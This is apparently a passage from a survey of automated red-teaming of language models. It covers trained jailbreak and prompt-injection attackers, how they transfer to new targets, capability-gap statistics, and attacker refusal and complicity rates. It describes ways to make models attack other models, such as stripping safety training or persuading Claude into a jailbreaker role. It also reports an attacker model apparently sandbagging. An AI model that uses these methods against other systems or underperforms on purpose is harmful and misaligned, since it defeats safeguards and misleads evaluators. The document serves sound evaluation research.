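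For jailbreaks, the reward comes from a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The attacker can cheat by supplying the forbidden content itself. In the library example, it could write "the gardener did it" and ask for a French translation, and the reply would then name the culprit. One filter therefore rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change. Another rejects conversations that don't look like something a real user would write. For prompt injections, the checks can also enforce a length limit or the expected document format.

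These filters bring the measured rate closer to the rate of failures that a real adversary could exploit, but they can't remove every trick. In one case, a defender was instructed to avoid emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, and the automatic grader treated the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues, who describe this case, say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

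OpenAI tested GPT-Red by recreating a public prompt-injection competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human attackers. The scenarios and goals were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against models from the same family as the target.

Another test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI had built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and gave both the same tools, so the difference comes from the training. In a third test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive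 item to $0.50.

### How well training transfers to new targets

A trained attacker can fairly test a new target only if its skill transfers to that target. *Not All Turns Matter* has the most detailed evidence on this transfer. The table shows ASR@1 in percent for the same 3B attacker model after different kinds of training, averaged over three sets of goals.

| Trained against | Tested on Qwen 2.5 7B | Tested on gpt-oss-20b | Tested on Llama 3.1 8B |
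|---|---|---|---|
| No target (untrained) | 43.0 | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.9 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5 | 80.1 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 51.2 | 78.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 | 84.3 | 87.4 |

An attacker trained against Qwen succeeds less than half as often against the other two models. It still succeeds about twice as often against them as the untrained attacker does, so some of what it learned applies beyond Qwen. But a tester who used it to rank the three models would exaggerate Qwen's weakness.

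Training against two targets is the obvious remedy. An attacker trained this way reached 89.6% on Qwen, which it had not seen, but Qwen is the easiest target in the table, and this is only slightly above the 86.5% and 87.0% that attackers trained on just one of the other models reached. Tests on commercial models are more informative. The attacker with two training targets achieved 74.8% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 77.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single attempt. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which trained a component that steers an attacker's messages, also found better transfer with training conversations from Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku than from Llama alone.

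Details of the reward can matter as much as the choice of target. In *Not All Turns Matter*, adding a small penalty for every refusal raised an attacker's success rate against the Gemma model it trained on from 76.5% to 83.9%, but lowered its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70.2% to 31.2%. With the penalty, the attacker seems to learn exactly where one model's refusals begin, and another model refuses at different points.

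Other studies report more encouraging results. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a 4B model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Terra, then tested it on six targets it had not trained against. It had some success against all six and did better than a fixed set of attacks on each. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained a system to learn which attack instructions to combine. After training on either Mistral 7B or Llama 3 70B, the system did better against the other model than random combinations did. These comparisons establish that transferred skill beats a weak alternative, but not that the attacker is equally strong against every target, which a ranking requires.

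Feng and colleagues report transfer rates for SEMA of 85.1% to 92.6% on AdvBench, but these rates include only messages that had already succeeded against another model, which favours easier goals and better messages. SEMA did less well in their tests against gpt-oss-20b, which was not a training target. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SEMA scored 36.0% on AdvBench, compared with 21.2% for Crescendo, and both scored 15.1% on HarmBench.

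### Dependence on the judge and on later defences

An attacker can also learn the preferences of its training judge. *Not All Turns Matter* used HarmBench's classifier for both training and testing, then repeated the tests with GPT-4o as a stricter judge. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of the attacker trained against two models fell from 87.4% to 69.4%. Crescendo's rate fell from 21.7% to 9.1%, though it had not been trained with the classifier, so at least part of the trained attacker's drop reflects the stricter standard. The trained attacker still did far better than Crescendo under GPT-4o. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also found that its trained attackers beat their untrained starting model on new kinds of goals, even though one type of judge supplied the rewards and another scored the test.

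Developers can also fit a target to an attacker by training the target on the attacker's conversations. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on safety data that Ren and colleagues had built with ActorBreaker. ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 21.4% to 8.8%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 79.2% to 77.4%. A tester who used only ActorBreaker would have reported that the training made the model much safer.

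The same caution applies to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a user's message. For indirect injections, which arrive through documents and tools, Wallace and colleagues also set aside especially strong attacks and whole types of scenario. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in those sets. Some of the failures may be grading errors, but the gap is too wide for the 0.05% failure rate to represent prompt injection in general.

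### Rerunning a trained attacker

Other researchers can rebuild an attacker made of prompts and code, but they often change it in the process. *ATTCK-R* (2026) took X-Teaming from its public repository, raised the turn limit from seven to eight to match other methods, and ran it against targets with an added layer of protection. According to the paper, the absolute success rates should therefore differ somewhat from the original ones.

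Using a trained attacker also requires its weights, or the code and compute to train it again. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent adversaries from using it, so nobody outside the company can check its figures or run it on a competitor's model. SEMA's paper links to a code repository, but *Not All Turns Matter* describes the code as unavailable and compares its own attacker with SEMA's published figure of 39% on gpt-oss-20b instead of rerunning SEMA.

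Retraining an attacker from public code may not reproduce the original. Feng and colleagues observed that SEMA can learn different styles of attack in different training runs, even with the same starting model and training target. The confidence intervals in *Not All Turns Matter* account for the choice of goals and the randomness of conversations, but not for differences between training runs. Sharing the trained weights lets others use the same attacker, but also makes it available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

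## How the attacker model's capability changes the measured result

Most testers run an existing method such as Crescendo with whichever general-purpose model they have at hand, rather than train their own attacker. Changing only that model can raise the success rate against the same target from a few percent of the goals to a third or more.

### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 500 attacker-target pairs from different model families and sizes. They used Crescendo and three attacks that put the whole request in a single message. Each attack had up to 25 steps for each of 50 HarmBench goals, and the best step counted. They removed the attacker models' refusals beforehand so that willingness to attack would not be mistaken for skill.

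Each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law and psychology to physics, served as the measure of its general capability. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. Success against any particular target fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker.

A short formula combines the two patterns. It uses the logit of a proportion p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The logit is 0 at 50% and stretches the ends of the scale, so a step from 90% to 95% counts for more than a step from 50% to 55%. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' logits:

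gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable of the two. The logit of the success rate is then a straight line in the gap. With the median slope and intercept from the study, the line is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 · gap − 0.79.

Take a target that scores 0.62 on the exam, which has a logit of 0.49. The table works through three attackers.

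| Attacker's score | Attacker's logit | Gap | 1.73 · gap − 0.79 | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.34 | −3.10 | 4% |
| 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.69 | −1.98 | 12% |
| 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.79 | 31% |

The target is the same in every row. On 50 goals, the weakest attacker would achieve about two and the strongest about sixteen. An attacker only as capable as the target would succeed less than half the time, because the intercept is negative. To reach a 50% success rate against this target, an attacker would need to score about 0.72.

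With this slope, each increase of 1 in the gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. Keeping the same attacker for years can therefore make results misleading. Suppose a developer tests a model that scores 0.45 and later its successor, which scores 0.62, each time with an attacker that scores 0.45. The predicted success rate falls from 31% to 12%. The formula has no term for safety training, so it predicts this drop from the capability scores alone, though the developer might credit better safety training. If the attacker had also improved to 0.62, the predicted rate would have stayed at 31%. The new model resists the old attacker better, but people who want to misuse it will have newer attackers too. Panfilov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human testers, whose abilities don't grow with each model release.

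### What the curve leaves out

Early Llama models are the clearest outliers, resisting attacks far better than expected from their modest exam scores, probably because Meta trained them to refuse very readily. The capability gap doesn't account for safety training, which can differ considerably between models with the same score. The curve describes a typical target, so a tester who finds a success rate well below it has some reason to think the target's defences are unusually good.

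Attack success correlates more strongly with the attacker's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with its scores in science, technology and mathematics. That makes sense if attacking another model is mostly a matter of persuasion, and Panfilov and colleagues conclude that developers should measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities. The evidence is indirect, though. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in physics, so the two are hard to separate, and a psychology exam tests knowledge about people rather than the ability to persuade them.

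An attacker model has to stay in a role for several turns and notice when a reply has drifted from the goal, without revealing its plan. Multiple-choice exams don't test these skills, so a model can do very well on them and still be a bad attacker.

The prediction is also more sensitive to exam scores near the top of the scale. According to the formula, raising an attacker's score from 0.45 to 0.50 increases the odds of success by about 40%, while raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 more than doubles them. A few faulty exam questions or a different way of prompting the exam could therefore noticeably change the prediction for a strong model. The values 1.73 and −0.79 also come from a single budget, up to 25 steps with only the best one counted, and from four attacks, only one of which was multi-turn. The direction of the effect is likely to carry over to other multi-turn attackers, but these values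 may not.

### Four reasoning models with the same instructions

Strong models of roughly the same generation can differ greatly as attackers. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) compared four reasoning models, which work through a problem in a private scratchpad before they answer. Each was given the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, which included the harmful goal. The setup had no planner, rewriting step or code to delete refusals. The attacker opened with "Hi!" and then had ten turns to get the target to meet the goal.

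The experiment comprised 2,520 conversations across nine targets and 70 goals in seven categories. Three judge models scored every reply for harm from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

| Attacker | Goals with the top score | Average harm score | Refusals by targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
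| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

Chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest results in the table. The preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals of 81% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% to 23% for Qwen3. The intervals for DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini overlap almost entirely, and which is the better attacker depends on the measure. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped its attack after a success, and sometimes began to refuse in response to what it had obtained. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, which raised its average score.

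Qwen3 often told the target which questions it planned to ask or explained its tactics, despite instructions to hide them. At other times it confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Its failure had little to do with knowledge. If general capability alone explained why Qwen3 did worse than DeepSeek-R1, the slope of the capability-gap curve would imply a difference in capability as large as that between exam scores of 0.30 and 0.82. This conversion is rough because the two studies count success differently, but Qwen3 235B is not nearly that much weaker than DeepSeek-R1.

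The study's best-known figure is an overall success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 goals. A goal counts as a success if any of the four attackers drew a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets, so each goal was tried in 36 conversations. The percentages in the table are also pooled over the nine targets. Only DeepSeek-V3 came close to the overall rate on its own. Across all four attackers, it gave a top-scoring reply on 63 goals, compared with 43 for GPT-4o, 23 for Llama 3.1 70B and two for Claude 4 Sonnet. Top-scoring replies were rare in every category, ranging from 2.3% of replies on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime.

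General capability also explains the targets' results poorly. Llama 3.1 70B, the oldest of the nine targets except GPT-4o, was among the most resistant, while the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 50 goals.

Hagendorff and colleagues believe that these attackers work because they reason privately. To check, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason privately, on a random subset of goals. Only four of 900 target replies received the top score. The researchers call advanced reasoning "essential" for high success rates, but this is true at most for attackers given only a system prompt. GPT-4o, which also doesn't use a private scratchpad, did well as ActorBreaker's attacker model. Qwen3 does reason, and its average harm score was lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.89, although the two ran on different numbers of goals.

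They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models erodes the safety of earlier ones. Four attackers released at about the same time can't show a trend across generations. Panfilov's many pairs are better evidence for that claim.

### Frontier models as attackers in 2026

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, May 2026) used much stronger attackers. Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 attacked one another and themselves. The attacker's goal was to get the target to write a persuasive essay against an established consensus, such as an argument that the Earth is flat. The attacker received short instructions and had five turns per conversation, with ten conversations for each of six topics. A conversation counted as a success if any of the five replies contained the essay. The table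 gives the share of each pair's 60 conversations that succeeded.

| Attacker | Grok 4.20 as target | Qwen3.5-397B as target | Claude Opus 4.7 as target | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 5% | 30% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 15% | 28% | 58% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 40% | 65% | 41% |

The attackers' averages range from 12% to 41%, a narrower range than the targets' averages, which run from 11% to 51%. Nogueira and colleagues nevertheless describe the difference between attackers as larger than any difference between targets. The figures for Opus as an attacker are probably too low, because a default limit on output length cut off some of its messages mid-sentence and the targets then treated the request as confused.

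Grok requested the essay in every conversation, whereas Qwen declined to request some of the essays, so unwillingness doesn't explain Grok's low score as an attacker. Grok rarely tried presenting the essay as a fictional character's words, though its instructions suggested this, and it tended to get stuck in a loop of refusals.

On the diagonal, each model attacks itself, so the capability gap is zero. The success rates there are 0% for Grok, 28% for Qwen and 65% for Opus. Their average of 31% matches the value Panfilov's curve gives for equally capable models, but this is a coincidence because the goals and budget differ. The rates vary widely even though the gap is the same, and the best attacker, Opus, is also the easiest target. Part of the reason may be that Opus is more permissive about such essays. It wrote one in its first reply in 17% of conversations, often with a note that the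 text was one-sided, and those conversations barely test the attacker's skill.

Nogueira and colleagues then held the target fixed at Qwen3.5-397B and varied the attacker. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from an earlier generation, succeeded in 6 of 60 conversations. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 (4B, 35B and 397B) succeeded in 16, 16 and 17, and Opus in 24. A hundredfold increase in size within Qwen3.5 barely changed the number of successes, but switching to a different generation or developer changed it substantially.

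Some of that flatness could come from the Qwen attackers refusing to make the request on certain topics, but it remains on creationism, flat Earth and climate denial, where every attacker made the request at least 80% of the time. On those three topics, the counts out of 30 are 6 for the old model, 16, 16 and 17 for the Qwen3.5 family, and 23 for Opus. The result doesn't refute the capability-gap curve, because the experiment compares sizes rather than exam scores, and models that share a training process may be much closer in capability than their sizes suggest. It does mean that parameter count is a poor indicator of an attacker's strength.

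### Reading a low rate from a weak attacker

Harm scores alone cannot distinguish a weak attacker from an effective defence. Two of the smaller experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, one with a weak attacker and one with defended targets, produced almost the same scores. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 attacked ordinary targets, and 4 of 900 replies got the top harm score, with an average of 0.885. In the second, the stronger attacker DeepSeek-R1 faced targets that received a safety reminder with every incoming message, and 5 of 900 replies got the top score, with an average of 0.855.

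A low success rate from a weak attacker supports the limited claim that the target resisted an attacker of this strength, using this method, within this budget. This can be useful to a developer, because many people who would misuse a model have only a small open model or a script they found online. The claim doesn't extend to better attackers, which become cheaper every year.

A weak attacker also makes targets harder to compare, because it pushes all the results towards zero. For example, if two targets score 0.62 and 0.75 on MMLU-Pro, an attacker that scores 0.30 should succeed on about 4% of goals with the first and 1.5% with the second, or about two successes and one on 50 goals. An attacker that scores 0.62 should succeed on 31% and 14%, or about sixteen successes and seven. The odds ratio between the targets is the same for both attackers, but only the stronger attacker makes the difference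 visible with a realistic number of goals.

The ranking of targets can stay the same even when the attacker's capability changes. In the test by Nogueira and colleagues, all three attackers ranked the targets in the same order, including Grok, the weakest attacker. But Grok's results for the two most resistant targets differed by only three successful conversations out of 60, which could easily be luck.

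High success rates are more informative than low ones. When the same researchers used the old Qwen2.5-7B as the target, every attacker they tried averaged at least 78%, including Qwen2.5-7B itself, and Opus reached 95%. So even a weak attacker can expose a weak target. Testing an attacker on a weak target also shows whether it can attack at all. Qwen2.5-7B got essays from a copy of itself in 78% of conversations, so its 10% rate against Qwen3.5-397B reflects the newer model's resistance rather than a complete inability to attack. But Opus succeeded in 40% of conversations with that same target, so an attacker that succeeds against a weak target may still be too weak to show how vulnerable a stronger one is.

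A better approach is to run several attackers of increasing strength and check whether the success rate is still rising at the strongest one. If it is, even that attacker has probably not reached the highest rate possible. If the rate has levelled off close to zero, the case for robustness is better, provided that the strong attackers really tried. On the two topics that Qwen3.5-397B refused most firmly, Opus did no better than the small attackers and failed in all ten conversations on each. This is better evidence of robustness than ten failures by Qwen2.5-7B would be, but ten failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

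### Whether scaffolding can make up for a weak model

A serious objection to this emphasis on the model is that good scaffolding (the code, instructions and other models around the attacker model) might let a modest model attack well, as Foot-in-the-Door did with the small GPT-4o-mini. If so, a low success rate from a weak model may only mean that the tester built poor scaffolding.

The capability-gap formula implies that scaffolding would have to multiply the odds of success of an attacker that scores 0.30 by about ten for it to do as well against the same target as one that scores 0.62. Some gains from earlier experiments can be converted to the same scale. PLAGUE's memory multiplied the odds of success against o3 by 1.4. One rewriting attempt per turn multiplied X-Teaming's odds by about five, though it also gave the attacker more tries. Training a 3B model on its own attacks multiplied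 its odds by about fourteen. These experiments used different attackers and targets, so the factors are only roughly comparable. They suggest that training can outweigh a large difference in general capability, but that a single piece of scaffolding usually can't.

Training also makes an attacker much stronger than the MMLU-Pro score of its underlying model would suggest. When Feng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the first ten turns, one of their three target-trained attackers had or tied for the highest success rate in eight of ten combinations of target and goal list. This measure favours attackers that talk for longer, so it disadvantages SEMA-Auto, which stops early.

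Scaffolding may help some attacker models more than others. Code that deletes refusals would help an attacker that provokes many of them, and a separate planner would help one that loses track of what it is doing. Neither would have helped Qwen3 235B much when it told the target about its tactics, though a filter on outgoing messages might have. But complicated scaffolding can be too much for a weak model, which has to follow longer instructions and return its output in the right format.

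To find out how far scaffolding compensates, a study has to vary the model and the scaffolding separately. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026), which argues for giving attackers a memory of their mistakes, has a suitable design. It compares a smaller and a larger Mistral model as attackers, with one fixed judge and six targets from three families, and labels each method with the capacity of the model that ran it so that readers can't mistake a better model for a better method. Mistral hasn't published the exact sizes of the two models, so "smaller" and "larger" are only relative.

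When an agent combines several models, it isn't obvious which model's score belongs in the formula. In X-Teaming, Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages, but GPT-4o wrote the plans and scored the replies. Using Qwen's score would make the scaffolding look very effective, even though part of that scaffolding was a stronger model. A study that reports success with a small attacker therefore has to list every model in the agent and its role.

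## When the attacker model refuses to attack

The safety training that makes general-purpose models decline harmful requests often makes them decline to write attacks as well. In the example of the library assistant, the attacker model is instructed to obtain the culprit's name. It may refuse to help reveal the ending. If it refuses in plain prose where the code expects a structured reply containing the next message, the code has nothing to send. Or it may stay in its role but soften the request, asking how crime writers usually choose a culprit. In each case the target doesn't reveal the name and the judge finds no violation, so the attempt counts in the target's favour even though it was never asked for the name.

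### Refusals, broken formats and softened requests

The attack method in *ATTCK-R* needs an attacker model that plans each message and returns the plan in a fixed format. Of the models tried, only the Qwen3 family did this consistently across JailbreakBench's 100 goals. The table compares Llama 3.3 70B, which often refused, with the Qwen3 attackers.

| Target | Goals with a usable attack from Llama 3.3 70B | Success rate with Qwen3 attackers |
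|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 65% |

If missing attacks count as failures, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate against Llama 3.2 1B could be at most 16%, even if every usable attack succeeded. That figure would make the target look fairly robust, although attacks on it succeeded for 84% of the goals when the attackers did not refuse.

As the attacker, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused in prose, which broke the required format and stopped the run. At other times it filled in every field correctly but wrote no attack, and it and the target model talked at length without either raising the harmful request. Code that enforces the format can repair a broken reply but can't supply a missing attack. Better instructions made these harmless conversations less common, but not enough to make the model usable as an attacker.

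Even permissive models refuse some goals. *CoP* (Xiong, Chen and Ho, 2025), an attack that combines several ways of rewriting a single prompt, uses xAI's Grok-2 as its attacker because it seldom refuses and keeps to the required format. Grok-2 refused 16 of HarmBench's 400 text goals when given them directly. Thirteen of these were among the 200 standard goals, which ask openly for something harmful, and none were among the copyright goals.

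Xiong and colleagues got rid of these refusals by first having Grok-2 turn the goal into an initial attack prompt. Rewriting can also weaken a request or change its subject, so a judge scores each new prompt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original goal. Their settings discard a prompt only if it scores 1, so a softened request can easily pass.

An attacker model that softens its requests is harder to detect than one that refuses. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that a model can correctly explain why an attack on it failed and still not turn that explanation into a stronger attack, even when it doesn't refuse. The paper calls this "sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance, but cautiously, because behaviour alone doesn't reveal a motive. Whatever the motive, weak requests are a poor test of the target's robustness.

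Good logs at least separate refusals from other failures. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) studies 400 attempts by language models to break into a computer. It records two signs of refusal: a safety block by the model's provider and a statement by the model that it refuses. It records both separately from technical errors, which can also prevent an attack.

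### The attacker complicity rate

The attacker complicity rate is the share of attacker messages that make the harmful request the experiment calls for. Nogueira and colleagues measured it in their five-turn essay experiment of May 2026, using Qwen3.5-397B to classify whether the first message of every conversation asked for the essay. Requests with a disclaimer or a fictional frame counted.

| Attacker | Creationism, flat Earth and climate denial | Vaccines are unsafe | Race and intelligence | Holocaust denial |
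|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 100% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 90% | 43% | 0% |

Attackers refuse mostly on the topics that the targets also resist most. Across the nine pairings of Grok, Opus and Qwen3.5-397B, the targets wrote 53 creationist essays in 90 conversations, but only 11 on race and intelligence and one denying the Holocaust. The newer Qwen models also refused more often than the older Qwen2.5-7B. If other model families develop in the same way, testers who upgrade their attacker may get one that is more skilled but less willing to attack.

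The meaning of a near-zero success rate depends on how often the attacker asked for the harmful content. Grok and Opus asked for Holocaust denial in about 55 of their 60 conversations and never obtained an essay. Pooled over the three targets, this result is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 5%, so it is evidence that the targets resist these attackers. Qwen3.5-397B obtained one essay in 30 conversations, but none of its first messages asked for one, so we can infer almost nothing about the targets from its low rate.

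That single essay also shows a gap in the measure. Unless the judge or the classifier made a mistake, Qwen must have made the request in a later message, and the measure counts only the first. A first-message rate would suit Crescendo even less, because Crescendo opens with a harmless question by design. For a gradual attacker, the tester needs to check whether it makes the request at any point in the conversation.

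### What dividing by complicity repairs

Suppose a target yields in 40% of real attempts and the attacker makes the request in half of its attempts. If the target never volunteers the harmful content, the raw success rate is

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20%.

Dividing the raw success rate by the complicity rate recovers the 40%. Without this correction, a reluctant attacker would score 20% and a willing attacker of equal skill would score 40% on the same target. The corrected rate still rests on only 50 tests of the target out of 100 attempts, and 20 successes in 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%.

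The division also assumes that the target would have yielded just as often in the attempts the attacker refused to make. That is reasonable if the attacker refuses at random, but refusals cluster on the most harmful goals. Suppose a list has 50 milder goals and 50 severe ones, and the attacker attempts only the milder ones. The target yields on 20 of them, so the raw rate is again 20% and the corrected rate is 40%. If a willing attacker would have succeeded on only two of the severe goals, the true rate for the whole list is 22%, which is much closer to the raw rate. The corrected rate is accurate only for the milder goals.

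The results of Nogueira and colleagues show the same problem. Averaged over all six topics, Qwen3.5-397B had a success rate of 34% and a complicity rate of 73%, while Opus had 41% and 97%. Dividing success by complicity gives 47% for Qwen and 42% for Opus, which reverses their order. Yet on the three topics where both models always made the request, Opus succeeded in 69% of conversations and Qwen in 56%. The division is equivalent to assuming that Qwen would have had average success on the topics it avoided, but those were the hardest.

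Correcting each topic separately is better but still fragile. On race and intelligence, Qwen made the opening request in 13 of 30 conversations and obtained 7 essays, for a corrected rate of 54%. Opus made the request in all 30 and obtained 4 essays, or 13%. Qwen may have been unusually persuasive when it asked, but some of its essays may have followed later requests, which the complicity rate doesn't count. The published rate combines all three targets, so it can't be used to correct the result for any one of them. For Holocaust denial, the complicity rate was zero, so the correction can't be calculated.

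When the attacker gets several attempts per goal, the tester has to correct for refusals on single attempts, before computing ASR@k. With five independent attempts per goal and the 20% raw rate from the first example, at least one attempt succeeds on 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of goals. Dividing that by 0.5 gives an impossible 134%. Correcting the single-attempt rate first gives 20% / 0.5 = 40%, so a fully willing attacker would have succeeded on 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92% of goals.

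### Getting a willing attacker

Testers have four main ways around refusal, and each produces a different attacker.

| Remedy | Effect on ability | Availability to others | Risk of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a permissive model | None, but stronger models that refuse are excluded | Anyone with access to the model | Little is added, since the model is already available |
| Fine-tune an attacker | More willing, but possibly weaker outside its training conditions | Depends on whether the weights are public | Others get a ready-made attack tool |
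| Remove safety training from every attacker | Knowledge barely changes, instruction-following often suffers | Requires models with downloadable weights | The models also answer harmful requests themselves |
| Persuade a refusing model | Keeps the model's full ability, with some relapses | Anyone with the prompts, while they still work | The prompts also help people who want to misuse the model |

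Choosing a permissive model is the simplest solution, but willingness is a poor guide to skill. In the essay experiment, Grok made every request but was the weakest of the three main attackers. In *ATTCK-R*, the largest willing attacker had 32 billion parameters, and the paper warns that its results may not carry over to more capable attackers. A tester who selects for willingness has somewhat less control over capability, which also affects the measured rate.

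Fine-tuning can make a model write attacks it would otherwise refuse to write. After GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of single attack messages to create an attacker called ADVERSA-Red. ADVERSA-Red pursued five goals against each of three target models, in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. It succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6 and once each against Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

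ADVERSA-Red still refused to attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini. The wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's own safety training. If so, the attacker's refusal rate depends partly on the target, and correcting for refusals requires a separate rate for each target. Owiredu-Ashley describes the loss as 3 of 10 possible attack turns, but the reported average of 8.2 rounds over five conversations implies about 41 rounds. A loss of 3 rounds in 41 is too small to explain much of Gemini's resistance.

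Training ADVERSA-Red on single messages left another weakness. In early runs of up to 30 turns, it began to drop its goal and copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns, and eventually thanked the target for its insights. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift. A lower turn limit and an instruction to stay on the goal reduced the problem. A log that counts only explicit refusals would not record this drift.

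Panfilov and colleagues removed safety training from all 22 of their attacker models. Scores on MMLU-Pro, the exam they used to plot their capability-gap curve, changed by at most four percentage points. But on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, seven models lost more than ten points, and the largest loss was 18. The altered models may therefore have become worse at attacking in a way that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure.

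Some of the altered models also answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to do so. To counter this, Panfilov and colleagues trained them further on ordinary instructions. They counted an attempt as a failed jailbreak if the attacker didn't produce a correctly formatted message, which they attributed to the attacker's lack of ability. This rule suits a study of attackers, but it lets the attacker's formatting errors improve the target's score.

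The developers of the strongest models often don't release the weights, so outsiders can't remove the safety training. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) instead persuaded such models to take the attacker's role. An experienced human tester talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it knowingly agreed to help with jailbreaking for the sake of safety. The researchers then placed the same conversation at the start of other models' context. They call the resulting attackers J2.

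The conversation worked on ten of the twelve other models and versions the researchers tried. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing even after it had agreed. OpenAI's o3 also reversed itself, but mostly after it had finished attacking, so it remained usable. Some of the persuaded models were very capable attackers. With up to ten rounds of planning and attack for each of nine strategies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved 97.5% of 200 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, and o3 achieved 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

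DeepSeek-R1 also failed as an attacker, because it took the harmful goal as a request to itself and refused. Yet it was one of the two best attackers in the experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues, which used different instructions. A complicity rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and a tester can't reuse the rate from a study that gave the same model different instructions.

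Publishing an attacker model lets others check the results but also makes misuse easier. Kritz and colleagues couldn't run GOAT on HarmBench because GOAT's attacker model was private. Owiredu-Ashley lists ADVERSA-Red among the released tools but withholds the prompts that succeeded, which offers limited protection if anyone can use the model to write more. But people can already remove the safety training from open models cheaply, so one more willing attacker may add little to what a determined person can do. *ATTCK-R* didn't try to remove safety training, partly for lack of time and resources and partly because the work is sensitive. It argues for controlled facilities where researchers can test frontier systems under access restrictions, without spreading the attack tools widely.

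## Stopping rules, retries and the judge inside the loop

Even with a willing attacker model, the measured success rate depends on how many tries the code allows and which replies the judge counts as successes. Published attackers differ on both, so Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to hold these conditions fixed. It divides an attacker into five modules: the judge, the strategy, message generation, the rewriting of failed messages, and flow control. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming from these modules and ran them on the 159 standard HarmBench goals. Qwen 2.5 32B wrote the messages for all five attackers and every judge ran on GPT-4o, so differences between the attackers can't come from the models they used.

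The attackers still use different rules for when to retry. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo retries when the judge gives a reply the lowest score. Foot-in-the-Door retries when the reply contains a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", and X-Teaming retries unless the score beats the best one so far. If the library assistant politely changes the subject, X-Teaming may well try again, while Foot-in-the-Door moves on as if the assistant had answered.

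### Ten interactions instead of fifty

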